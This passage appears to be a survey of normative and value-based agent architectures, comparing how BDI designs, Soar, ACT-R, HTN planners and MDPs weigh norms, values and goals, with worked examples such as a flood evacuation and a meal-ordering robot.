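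Proofs like these support N-2APL's design, but the paper reports no experiment. One proof shows that scheduling around prohibitions that end at a set time, such as a ban on drilling before 9 am, is also intractable, so N-2APL leaves them out. An N-2APL agent that gave the ban a higher priority than the drilling would drop its plan to drill instead of waiting until nine.

In the evacuation case, an N-2APL agent would ignore the commander's rewards, because N-2APL has sanctions but no rewards. If rescuing the workers had a higher priority than avoiding any of the sanctions, the agent would attempt the rescue. But if keeping its helicopters had a higher priority than the rescue, it would drop every evacuation plan, even one that used only the road, because each would violate Norm 2.

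### Checking plans for violations

A norm may rule out one way of carrying out a plan but allow others. An earlier system, Normative AgentSpeak(L), handles prohibitions by suppressing plans that would violate them, but it can suppress only a very specific instance of a plan or all of its instances. In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues propose a more precise method. Suppose a flood-response agent has a plan to evacuate people from area X to area Y, and areas 3 and 6 are unsafe. A norm forbids evacuating people to unsafe areas, so the agent adds the conditions Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6 to the evacuation step. It can still use the plan to evacuate people to other areas.

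The time this takes grows with the product of the number of plans, the number of steps in each plan and the number of active norms. With 100 ten-step plans and 20 active norms, the agent makes 20,000 checks. In the simplest version, it adopts the first plan instance that satisfies all the conditions. Meneguzzi and colleagues consider this inadequate because an agent sometimes can't complete a task without violating a norm, so they add a method that ranks plans by utility.

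Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, develop this method further. Their agent, called ν-BDI, simulates each applicable plan instance before choosing one, and counts the norms it would fulfil and violate:

utility = base utility + (fulfilments × fulfilment weight) − (violations × violation weight)

The base utility is the value of achieving the plan's goals. In their example, area 1 is flooding. The plan is to isolate it, evacuate its people to another area and send in emergency crews from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the crews to come from areas 2 to 4. With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, the six possible instances score as follows:

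| People go to | Crews come from | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent takes the people to area 3 and sends crews from area 4. Before the plan starts, nothing indicates that area 2 is unsafe. It becomes unsafe when the agent isolates area 1, so the plan brings the prohibition into force. An agent that checked only the norms already in force would miss that prohibition.

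The scoring also has a weakness, because every violation has the same weight. Taking people to an unsafe area gets the same score as sending crews from too far away. If the fourth instance were unavailable, the agent would have no reason to avoid area 2 as long as the crews came from nearby. The designer could give each norm its own weight, but would then have to decide how much worse one violation is than another.

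The simulation assumes that every action succeeds and that the agent carries out one plan at a time. An agent with several intentions might therefore violate a norm through a combination of plans, none of which violates it alone. Meneguzzi and colleagues say their analysis and tests show that the method requires a reasonable amount of computation, but they publish no measurements and leave a detailed complexity analysis to future work.

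A designer can also make the agent stricter by setting both the base utility and the fulfilment weight to zero. Any plan with a violation then has a negative utility, and the agent can reject it as soon as the simulation reaches the first violation. A less strict option is to set a maximum number of violations for each plan.

### The evacuation in all three designs

Suppose the agent in the evacuation case has two plans: a helicopter flight that takes two hours and a road convoy that takes eight. Both violate Norm 2, and the flight also violates Norm 3. The plans have equal starting priorities in NBDI and equal base utilities in ν-BDI, where both weights are 1. The designs would then give these results:

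| Design | No deadline | Workers must be out within six hours |
|---|---|---|
| NBDI | Road | Road, two hours late |
| N-2APL, if the rescue has priority over every sanction | Road and helicopter both pass the check | Helicopter |
| N-2APL, if keeping the helicopters has priority over the rescue | No rescue | No rescue |
| ν-BDI with weights | Road | Road, two hours late |
| ν-BDI with full compliance | No rescue | No rescue |

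In ν-BDI, the convoy fulfils one norm and violates one, for a total of 0, while the flight fulfils one and violates two, for a total of −1. The agent would fly only if the designer set the flight's base utility more than 1 point above the convoy's, for example to reflect the time it saves.

Of the three, only N-2APL detects that the convoy would be late. However, it weighs the rescue against each prohibition separately, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the convoy when there is plenty of time. Combining the two methods would help, because the agent could first discard plans that would finish too late and then compare the violations in the rest.

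### Should an agent be able to break a norm?

One argument for treating norms as hard constraints is that other agents can then rely on them. Dignum and colleagues point out that norms make coordination easier because agents can anticipate what others will do. If robots in a corridor always keep to the right, each can plan its route without negotiating, but if they do so only when it suits them, each has to allow for exceptions by the others.

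Hard constraints are also simple to apply, because an agent can reject a plan at the first violation without knowing how bad the violation is. A designer can forbid evacuating people to an unsafe area even if they cannot estimate the harm it would cause.

This approach assumes that whoever writes the norms has foreseen the exceptions and avoided contradictions. In the evacuation case, the commander's norms contradict each other, since Norm 1 requires an evacuation that Norm 2 forbids. The agent has to break one of them, so it needs a way to choose which.

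Even consistent norms can have unforeseen exceptions. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a norm against deleting files, which an agent might reasonably break when a file contains a virus. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe autonomous vehicles working together after a disaster, where aircraft have rules about altitude and direction, and boats have rules about which way to turn to avoid a collision. They argue that it may be right for some of the vehicles to break these rules to rescue a critically ill survivor.

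These are good reasons to allow some violations, but they do not show that an agent will choose the right ones. An agent that weighs norms against its goals needs someone to set the sanctions and someone to decide how much they matter, and these may be different people:

| Design | Who sets the sanctions? | Who decides how much they matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Dignum and colleagues' loop | The society or organisation | The society or organisation, with the agent's own preferences deciding where its ranking leaves a gap |
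| NBDI | Whoever issues the norm, such as the commander | The agent, through the priorities of its desires |
| N-2APL | The organisation | The agent's programmer |
| ν-BDI | Nobody; the formula has no separate sanctions | The designer, through the weights |

In N-2APL, this division limits what the organisation can achieve. It can replace a warning with a blacklist, but the new sanction has no effect if the programmer has ranked it below all the agent's own goals. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that a selfish agent may, in the worst case, incur every sanction in the system. Likewise, a larger fine won't change John's behaviour if his programmer has given him priorities that ignore fines.

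N-2APL also assumes that the organisation detects every violation. If some violations go undetected, an agent that cares only about sanctions has reason to break a norm whenever it is unlikely to be caught. Dignum and colleagues write that a purely utilitarian agent complies if the probability of being caught multiplied by the punishment exceeds what it would lose by complying. They doubt that this is the only reason to comply, because a decent society also has a norm of meeting one's obligations. An agent with that norm has a reason to comply even when no one is watching. An agent could also judge a violation by the values it would serve or harm, such as the survivor's health.

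In N-2APL, a designer can make one prohibition absolute by giving its sanction a higher priority than any goal, while leaving the agent free to weigh other norms against its goals. An absolute prohibition makes sense when a wrong decision to violate it would do serious harm and justified exceptions are rare. For example, the household robot might have an absolute rule against giving its owner more than the prescribed dose, but be free to break a rule against entering a bedroom at night if she calls for help.

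## How do values enter the deliberation?

Values, such as privacy and health, are general standards for comparing outcomes. Suppose the household robot may enter a bedroom at night only if someone calls for help. Nobody calls, but the robot hears a heavy fall. The rule protects privacy, and its exception protects health. A robot that represented these values as well as the rule could work out that the fall is much like a call for help.

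A value differs from a goal because the agent never finishes pursuing it. The robot achieves the goal of delivering the medicine once its owner has the bottle, but her health never stops mattering to it. A preference is narrower than a value. The value of comfort, for example, could explain why someone prefers a five-star hotel to a hostel and a taxi to a bus. An agent either follows a norm or violates it, whereas an outcome can promote or demote a value to any degree. Norms often exist to serve values, as a speed limit serves safety.

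In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues use an agent's values to choose between its plans. They argue that people share mostly the same basic values and differ mainly in their priorities, which stay fairly stable over a lifetime. Values can also make unrelated decisions consistent. In their example, someone trying to lose weight may reasonably eat cake on their birthday, but it would be better to walk to the shop for it than to drive. Health matters to both choices, which a program with separate preferences for food and transport could easily miss.

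### Choosing a meal

Their main example is a robot that orders and serves meals for an elderly user. A value tree connects the robot's goals to what the user cares about:

| Level | In the example |
|---|---|
| The robot's main value | Support the user |
| Abstract values | Self-enhancement, conservation, self-transcendence |
| Concrete values | Following the user's decisions, health, wealth, sustainability |
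| Goals | A desired meal, a healthy meal, a cheap meal, a sustainable meal |

Each item serves something on the level above. The abstract values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to favour the same actions. Opposite values conflict, such as self-enhancement (personal success and power) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature). Cranefield and colleagues therefore stipulate that two opposed values cannot both be important at the same time. Their formula doesn't enforce this, so the designer has to choose numbers that satisfy it.

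The designer attaches these numbers to plans in the robot's goal-plan tree, to show how much each plan raises or lowers the user's values. Eating pizza, for example, lowers health by 5. The user can have toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local shop or pizza from a multinational chain. Adding up the numbers for choosing, preparing and eating each meal gives these totals (the paper calls the first value "desire"):

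| Meal | Enjoyment | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Chain pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

The figures for the local pizza are averages. Walking to the shop adds 4 to health, but the weather is good enough for a walk only half the time, so the expected gain is 2. Eating the pizza then subtracts 5 from health.

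Each value v has a target T(v), which stays fixed, and a current state S(v) on the same scale. The state falls over time if nothing promotes the value, so somebody who has gone without coffee for a long time needs it more urgently. The current importance of the value is

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

where the salience, sal(v, g), measures how much the value matters to goal g. Cranefield and colleagues use f(x) = (max{x, 0})². A value at or above its target therefore has no importance, and doubling the shortfall makes a value four times as important. This is the main difference from Nunes and Luck's softgoals, whose weights don't depend on how well off the user already is.

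The robot chooses the meal that would leave the lowest total importance. Suppose all the saliences are 1 and all the targets are 100, and the current states are 110 for enjoyment, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. A frozen meal would change these to 120, 60, 73 and 35. The shortfalls would then be 0, 40, 27 and 65, and their squares add up to 6,554. The second column of figures shows what happens if the user's health starts at 110 instead of 50:

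| Meal | Total with health at 50 | Total with health at 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | **6,554** | 4,954 |
| Toast | 7,641 | **4,041** |
| Local pizza | 9,521.25 | 6,712.25 |
| Chain pizza | 11,150 | 8,125 |

The robot serves the frozen meal in the first case and toast in the second. Toast is bad for the user's health in both cases, but in the second it leaves her health exactly on target, so the damage doesn't count against it.

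Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice in the first case was the local pizza, which comes third by their own formula. They may have listed the four states in the wrong order. If enjoyment is at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50, the local pizza comes first, with 5,951.25 against 6,225 for the frozen meal.

They also report that the frozen meal wins if all four values are equally important, and that toast wins if wealth overrides everything else. If wealth is somewhat more important than the rest and sustainability doesn't matter, they report that the chain pizza wins because it saves money. The chain pizza is cheaper than the local pizza, but the frozen meal is even cheaper and also healthier, so the chain pizza could beat the frozen meal only on enjoyment.

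### The constraint solver

A program could easily compare four meals one by one. Larger trees have many more combinations, and choices in one part of a tree can restrict choices in another. For example, the robot can't choose toast and then prepare a pizza. Visser and colleagues' summaries can't represent this kind of dependency.

Cranefield and colleagues therefore use a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that finds the best solution satisfying a list of conditions. Before the agent runs, their software translates the goal-plan tree into conditions like these:

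- The robot chooses exactly one plan for each goal.
- A goal has the same effect on the values as the plan chosen for it.
- A plan's effect is the sum of the effects of its subgoals.
- The food and the supplier must be the same throughout the tree.

When the robot has to provide a meal, the solver finds the choices that satisfy all the conditions and leave the lowest total importance. The robot then runs as an ordinary Jason program, except that each plan-rule in this part of the tree has an extra condition requiring that the solver chose that rule.

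This could leave the robot without back-up plans, as with the airline condition in Padgham and Singh's example. If the local shop were closed, every other meal would fail the extra condition. Cranefield and colleagues avoid this by exempting the recovery plan from the solver's choices.

The meal problem had 194 variables and 370 constraints. The solver took an average of 0.23 seconds over ten runs on an Intel Core i7 processor. This is fast enough for ordering a meal, but the test covered only one small problem, and Cranefield and colleagues left scalability to future work. The translation also happens in advance, so the agent can't change its plans while it is running.

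In this model, values affect only plan selection. When the solver starts, the robot has already adopted the goal of feeding its user. The user's values don't determine whether the robot should fetch her medicine first, and a low health state can't make the robot generate the goal of taking her for a walk.

### Deciding whether to follow a norm

Values can affect an earlier decision if the agent uses them to judge norms. One way to do this is value-based argumentation. Arguments attack one another, as in Rahwan and Amgoud's system, but each argument for an action also includes a value the action would promote. An attack succeeds unless the agent ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

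Suppose the household robot has a rule against entering a guest's bedroom at night, and it ranks health above privacy and privacy above convenience. It could then reason as follows:

| Situation | Value in favour of going in | Value in favour of staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest has left her phone in the kitchen | Convenience | Privacy | Stay out |
| The robot hears a heavy fall, and nobody answers when it knocks | Health | Privacy | Go in |

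The designer didn't have to foresee either situation. The values can also help the robot decide how to break the rule. It could go straight in or sound the house alarm first. Both options help the guest and intrude on her privacy, but the alarm would also wake everyone else. If nobody else is needed, the robot should go straight in.

In *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) represent exceptions to norms using arguments that can attack both other arguments and the attacks between them. In the robot's case, the argument from the bedroom rule attacks the argument for going in. The argument that the guest may be hurt attacks this attack, so the rule no longer blocks the action. The designer can therefore add new exceptions without changing the rule.

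However, a simple ranking ignores how much an action promotes or demotes a value. If health always outranks privacy, the robot has a reason to go into the guest's room every hour to check that she is breathing. Cranefield and colleagues' formula is less prone to this, because it gives little importance to a value that is close to its target. But unlike a ranking, the formula needs a number for every effect.

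The robot may also be wrong about the facts, since the noise could have been a falling suitcase. A ranking of values can't determine how likely an injury must be for the robot to go in.

### Values at every stage

*Agents dealing with Norms and Regulations*, by Kammler, Mellema and Dignum, presents an architecture in which values influence goals, plans and decisions about norms. They designed it to simulate how people respond to new policies, such as restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agent has needs, which are long-term goals that it can never fully achieve. Each need is like a container that gradually empties, and the agent refills it by achieving short-term goals. The agent's values determine which needs are most urgent and which short-term goals are most worth pursuing.

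Their example is a restaurant owner who learns of a new limit on the number of guests. The owner's most important need is to make money, and the owner's highest values are power and achievement. The agent that represents the owner reasons roughly like this:

1. **Context.** The limit reduces the restaurant's income, so the usual routine is no longer good enough.
2. **Goal generation.** The owner needs to make up for the lost income and adopts the goal of cutting costs.
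3. **Planning.** The owner decides to use cheaper meat in dishes with a lot of sauce and spices, such as goulash, where guests are less likely to notice.
4. **Norm breaking.** A group of regulars arrives with a new colleague when the restaurant is full. The limit promotes safety, which matters less to the owner than making money, so the owner lets in a few more guests than the rule allows.

A simulation that treated the limit only as a restriction would have predicted that the restaurant would lose income and eventually go bankrupt. Here the limit also leads to a new goal, which affects other people. Guests who care most about sustainability may stop coming if they find out about the meat.

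If an agent decides that breaking a norm isn't acceptable, it looks for another action that serves the same purpose. If it can't find one, it tries to make a new plan. If this also fails, it gives up the goal and generates a different one.

The agent doesn't go through all of this on every cycle. In a familiar situation, it can reuse an old plan with small changes. For example, if the regulars' usual beer has run out, they order a similar one. The check for a change of context serves much the same purpose as Schut and Wooldridge's reconsider function.

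Kammler and colleagues criticise BOID because an agent's type stays the same throughout its life, whereas people's reasons for following a norm depend on the context. Their own agents also keep the same value priorities throughout a simulation, but the context determines which norms and goals are relevant, so an agent can still behave differently in different situations. They use the restaurant example to show how their design should work, but they had not yet implemented the design, so there is no evidence about how closely its agents resemble real people.

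The example also shows that reasoning from values doesn't make an agent ethical. The restaurant owner puts guests at risk, and this follows directly from the owner's values.

### Verifying ethical choices

A designer who wants an agent to behave ethically can specify the principles and then try to prove that the agent follows them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that a BDI agent applying a given ethical policy always chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. A formal proof covers every situation in the model it uses, whereas tests can try only some of the situations an agent might face.

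In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied formal verification to a different design, in which a separate component called a governor assesses the robot's options and removes all but the most ethical. A designer can add a governor to an existing robot without rewriting the rest of its program. But a governor that only removes options can't help if the robot never considered the right one.

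Proofs like these could be useful for the meal robot. If its program did choose the local pizza in the first case, an attempt to prove that it always picks the meal with the lowest total would have failed and revealed the mistake.

The guarantee has three limits, however. An agent that acts to the best of its beliefs may still serve a dangerous meal if it doesn't know that the user has a nut allergy. The most ethical plan in the library may be a bad one. And the proof shows only that the agent follows its policy, which may itself be wrong.

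The third limit is the hardest to remove. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) discuss which properties a designer should try to verify, given that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argue that asking the people affected for their values does not guarantee that a system is correct.

### Where do the numbers come from?

The figures for the meal robot are made up, and the result can depend on small differences between them. The designer decided that toast lowers the user's health by 10. If she had decided that it had no effect, toast would have won the first case, with 6,541 against 6,554 for the frozen meal. It is hard to see how anyone could establish which figure is right, or whether losing a point of health is as bad as losing a point of wealth.

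Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning these numbers from people. They divide the problem into two parts: what each value means in a particular setting, and how much weight a particular person gives it. For example, a traveller who cares about efficiency and sustainability has a choice of two routes:

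| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The traveller values efficiency more than sustainability but takes the slower motorway because it saves so much fuel. Someone inferring the traveller's values from this choice alone might conclude that sustainability came first. The method must therefore account for how much each route promotes each value.

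It has two stages:

1. **Meaning.** Experts compare pairs of action sequences, such as two car journeys, with respect to one value at a time and judge how much better one is than the other. A neural network uses these comparisons to learn how much each action promotes the value.
2. **Weights.** The program observes how one person behaves. It then adjusts the weights until an agent that maximised the weighted total would take the same actions equally often in the same situations. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do.

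Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages in two simulations, repeating each experiment ten times. They then checked how often the learned values correctly predicted which of two randomly selected action sequences a simulated agent would prefer:

| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Deal with a fire in a high-rise building | Drive across a network based on Shanghai's roads |
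| Values | Professionalism, and "proximity", or saving as many lives as possible | Sustainability, comfort and efficiency |
| Size | 1,200 states | 714 road segments |
| Pairs of sequences compared | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Correct predictions | 99.2 to 99.6 per cent | 95.0 to 99.8 per cent |

In Firefighters, the program also recovered the agents' weights almost exactly. It was less accurate in Roadworld. One agent gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Cars use less fuel on faster roads, so efficiency and sustainability usually favour the same route, and several sets of weights can explain the same journeys.

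This matters if the agent has to explain its choices or deal with new circumstances. A navigation program with the estimated weights would predict most of this driver's choices correctly, but it would wrongly list sustainability as one of its reasons for choosing a route. If the driver then bought a car that used less fuel on slow roads, the program might start recommending routes the driver didn't want.

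The results show that the method can recover values when its assumptions hold. The simulated agents maximised a weighted total, as the program assumes. The program learned the weights using the agents' complete decision rules, which nobody could get for a real person, so it didn't have to estimate those rules from a limited number of observed journeys. It also started with a list of the relevant values and assumed that everyone understood them in the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results extend to real data. They have tried a similar method on a real dataset, but only for single decisions, not sequences of actions.

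The method would also need changes before it could supply the numbers for the meal robot. It could learn how much each meal promotes health, but it gives each value a constant weight. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, the importance of health depends on the user's current state. Someone who eats salad all week and pizza on Saturday would seem to have moderate weights for health and enjoyment, and a robot with these weights would have no reason to treat Saturday differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues plan to investigate weights that vary with the context.

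A more basic difficulty is that people don't always act on their values. If the owner eats pizza most evenings, the robot will infer that health matters little to her and will keep ordering pizza. But she might tell it that she cares a lot about her health and wishes she ate better. The designer then has to decide whether the robot should give more weight to her actions or her words.

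## How do other agent architectures divide the same work?

BDI agents keep explicit records of goals and plans, even when one step of the program selects both. Other architectures divide the work differently, and some have no goals. To compare them, it helps to ask where goals come from, how the agent chooses among goals, how it chooses the means to achieve them, and where a norm or value could affect the result.

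### Layers of behaviour

In 1986, Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture, which controls a robot through layers of simple behaviours that run in parallel. Each layer connects sensors to motors. The lowest might steer the robot away from obstacles, and the next might make it wander. A higher layer can replace the inputs of a lower one or block its outputs. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons present subsumption as an architecture for behaviour-based decisions and PRS as one for BDI decisions.

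A household robot of this kind could have a layer that heads for the charger's signal when the battery is low. The robot would charge without having a goal to charge, because its designer chose between charging and wandering when she wired the layers together. This makes the robot fast, and it has no plan that could go out of date. But it would struggle to deliver medicine from a kitchen it can't see, because that task requires remembering who asked for what. The designer would also have to wire in any norms. A layer that stopped the robot at bedroom doors at night would also stop it on its way to a guest who had fallen, unless she had wired in that exception.

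Three-layer architectures keep fast behaviours at the bottom and add two slower layers. A planner at the top produces a plan, and a sequencer in the middle turns it into a series of behaviours and handles failures. For example, if a robot meets a chair in the hall, the bottom layer steers it round the chair. If the hall is blocked, the sequencer tries the dining room, and the planner makes a new plan only if that also fails.

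These layers differ mainly in speed, whereas deliberation chooses goals and means-ends reasoning chooses how to achieve them. A user usually gives the top layer its goals, but the planner may choose both goals and means. The sequencer also chooses means, using stored recipes much like plan-rules. A designer could put a norm in the planner, where the robot can weigh it against other things, or in the bottom layer as a fixed limit, such as a maximum speed near people.

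### Soar

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the oldest. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that it organises knowledge into operators, which can be as small as turning a wheel or as large as setting a table. Separate rules propose operators, evaluate them and apply the selected one. The household robot might have these rules:

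```
propose    owner wants medicine and has none  ->  deliver medicine
propose    battery below 20                   ->  charge
evaluate   battery above 8                    ->  delivering is better than charging
```

In Soar, rules that match the situation fire in parallel. With the battery at 18 per cent, the robot proposes both operators, and a separate rule makes delivering the preferred one. A fixed decision procedure then selects one operator. The AgentSpeak robot had no such step, and its programmer could only build the preference into the condition of the charging rule.

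If the robot's knowledge isn't sufficient, it reaches an impasse. This happens when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences don't settle which operator to select, or when the selected operator stays in place because the robot can't apply it immediately. Soar then creates a substate, in which the robot selects and applies further operators to resolve the impasse. The delivery could proceed as follows:

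1. The robot selects "deliver medicine", but no rule can deliver medicine in one step. This creates an impasse and a substate.
2. In the substate, rules propose going down the hall and going through the dining room. The robot has no preference between them, so it reaches a second impasse.
3. In a further substate, it imagines taking each route and finds that the hall is quicker. This produces a preference for the hall, which resolves the second impasse.
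4. Soar combines the reasoning from the substate into a new rule, a process called chunking. The next time the robot is in a similar situation, the rule produces the preference directly.

Soar therefore uses the same mechanism to choose between errands and to choose between routes. An operator can be a goal at one level while the robot chooses how to achieve it in the substate below. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes an operator's termination conditions as the state the operator is meant to achieve. The operator for picking up a block, for example, terminates when the robot is holding the block with its arm raised.

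Soar has less built-in commitment than IRMA. It reruns the decision procedure after each wave of rule firings, and deselects the current operator if its proposal no longer holds or another operator has become preferable. If a neighbour brings the medicine, the proposal to deliver it disappears and the robot stops. But small changes in the preferences could make the robot switch back and forth between operators, unless the programmer writes an evaluation rule that favours the current one.

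Norms and values fit naturally into Soar's evaluation rules. The Soar project's guide gives "never choose this operator in this situation" as an example of selection knowledge, which would suit an absolute prohibition. If the robot may break a norm, the programmer could instead mark the forbidden operator as worse than the alternatives. Soar also has numeric preferences for expected future reward, which could represent how much an operator promotes a value.

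### ACT-R

Researchers use ACT-R, the other long-established cognitive architecture, mainly to model human behaviour. Its working memory is a fixed set of buffers that each hold one item, including a goal buffer for the current goal. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the agent matches its rules against the buffers and fires one rule per cycle, and each cycle represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought.

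When several rules match, the choice depends partly on utilities that the agent has learned. A reward changes the utility U of every rule that has fired since the last reward:

U ← U + α(R − U)

Here α is the learning rate and R is the reward minus the time since the rule fired. Suppose the rule for taking the hall has a utility of 10, α is 0.2, and the robot receives a reward of 20 five seconds after firing the rule. R is then 20 − 5 = 15, and the rule's utility rises to 11. A rule for a slower route would gain less utility from the same reward.

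*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review that compares these architectures with agents built on language models, notes that learned utility separates whether a rule applies from how desirable it is. Padgham and Singh's situational scores make the same separation for BDI plans, but a programmer has to write the scores.

A rule can also change the contents of the goal buffer, so rules for switching goals compete with rules for pursuing the current one. The agent can keep the old goal in long-term memory, but retrieving it depends on how recently and how often the agent has used it. An ACT-R robot could therefore forget about the newspapers after a long errand. Such forgetting is a fault in a household robot but may be desirable in a psychological model of a person.

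In ACT-R or Soar, a programmer could write a norm as a rule or attach a negative reward to violations. With the second method, the agent can't explain its behavior, because its rules can't inspect the utilities. A household robot might learn to stay out of bedrooms at night but would have no record of the house rule that forbids entering them.

### Task networks

CANPLAN looks ahead with hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, but an HTN planner can also work on its own. Somebody gives it a set of tasks, and it breaks them down using stored methods. If no method applies to a task, it backtracks and tries another method for an earlier task.

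de Silva and Padgham (2004), in *A Comparison of BDI Based Real-Time Reasoning and HTN Based Planning*, developed a systematic way to translate between HTN and BDI systems. The main difference is when they act. de Silva, in *HTN Acting*, points out that an HTN planner looks ahead over the consequences of choosing one method over another, while a BDI agent alternates between choosing methods and acting.

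An ordinary HTN planner doesn't generate goals or select among them, since it has to find a plan for all its tasks. But a designer can build norms into it by requiring a condition to hold before, after or between particular steps. To enforce the house rule against carrying medicine and food together, she could require the robot to carry no food between picking up the medicine and handing it over.

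Stored methods can also lead to unnecessary actions when a planner combines them. In an example from de Silva and colleagues, a Mars rover has to test the soil at two locations and send the results from each. Its method for a soil experiment opens a connection, sends the results and closes the connection. Using this method twice gives a plan of 18 basic actions, two of which are unnecessary, because the rover closes the connection after the first experiment and reopens it for the second. De Silva and colleagues break up the method just enough to remove these two actions, keeping as much of the designer's structure as possible.

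### Goals from surprises

Goal-driven autonomy adds the goal generation that HTN planning lacks. The agent predicts what should happen as it carries out a plan and compares this with what it observes. If the two differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response and decides which of its goals to pursue.

Suppose the household robot expects a dry kitchen floor but finds water on it. It might infer that a pipe is leaking, form the goal of alerting its owner and do that before fetching the medicine. MADbot would need a motivation that monitored water, whereas any failed prediction can start this process in the household robot. The designer still has to supply knowledge about leaks and which goals they call for. Norms or values could affect both how the robot responds to the leak and whether it does so before fetching the medicine.

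In this design, information flows from plans to goals because the current plan determines what the agent expects. For example, a robot that had planned to mop the floor would expect the water.

An agent also needs a plan for a new goal, and Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues propose hierarchical goal networks to produce one. Their methods resemble HTN methods but break goals into subgoals rather than tasks into smaller tasks. Because the goals are declarative, an agent can check whether an unexpected event has already achieved or undone a subgoal.

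### One reward function

A Markov decision process (MDP) replaces separate goals with a single reward function. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a) for taking that action. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The solution is a policy, which specifies an action for every state. One way to find the best policy is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state until the values settle:

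V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + β Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

The sum covers every possible next state, and the best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum.

Suppose delivering the medicine has a value of 100 to the household robot and running out of power on the way has a value of −200. The robot is next to its charger, but charging first would delay the delivery and reduce its discounted value to 80. These figures and the probabilities below are invented.

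| Battery | Chance of running out | Value of going now | Value of charging first | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85 | 80 | Go now |
| 3 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −80 | 80 | Charge first |

Neither of BOID's fixed orders could give both results. The robot charges because that leads to the highest expected reward, without ever selecting charging as a goal.

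The designer can add values to the reward function as a weighted sum, like the value systems that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn from behaviour. She can represent a norm as a penalty, but a large enough reward will outweigh any finite penalty. For an absolute norm, she can remove the forbidden action from the states where the norm applies. A limit on daily doses is harder to represent because the state must include how many doses the owner has already had today, and each such addition multiplies the number of states.

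### MDP and BDI agents in the Tileworld

The number of states is the main obstacle to using MDPs. In the simplified Tileworld, an n × n grid has n² positions for the agent, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) states. A 3 × 3 grid has 4,608 states, a 5 × 5 grid has about 839 million and a 7 × 7 grid has about 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons put the limit for an exact solution at 4 × 4 or perhaps 5 × 5.

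They therefore compared a BDI agent with agents that used approximate MDP solutions. One kind of MDP agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. With three holes, this reduces the number of states for the 7 × 7 grid to 962,801. Another kind combined solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids to cover a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent. The BDI agent was Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent, which could see the whole grid. Each agent ran 20 times at each rate of change, and its score was the proportion of holes it reached.

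| Grid | MDP agents | BDI agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | The three-hole version did best | Planning took no time in its most favourable test | The best MDP agent did better |
| 20 × 20 | Three-hole version and moving window, with almost equal results | Planning took two steps | The BDI agent did far better in slowly changing worlds and was never worse |

In the fastest-changing worlds on the larger grid, the scores were close because holes vanished before any agent could reach them.

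A clear advantage of an exact policy in this task is that, when two holes are equally near, it prefers the one with several others close by. The BDI agent plans a route to one hole at a time, so it doesn't consider which other holes are near its target.

The result on the larger grid is weaker evidence about the two approaches in general. The agent with the moving window could see only three squares in each direction, which put it at a disadvantage from the start. Simari and Parsons call their approximations somewhat crude and their conclusions tentative. The experiment still shows that a BDI agent can beat an approximate MDP solution when the exact one is impractical to compute.

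### Turning plans into policies

*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) examines how MDP and BDI agents are related mathematically. It assumes that both have the same states, actions and transition probabilities. It defines an intention as a state the BDI agent has committed to reaching, and an "i-plan" as a sequence of actions for reaching that state from a given starting state.

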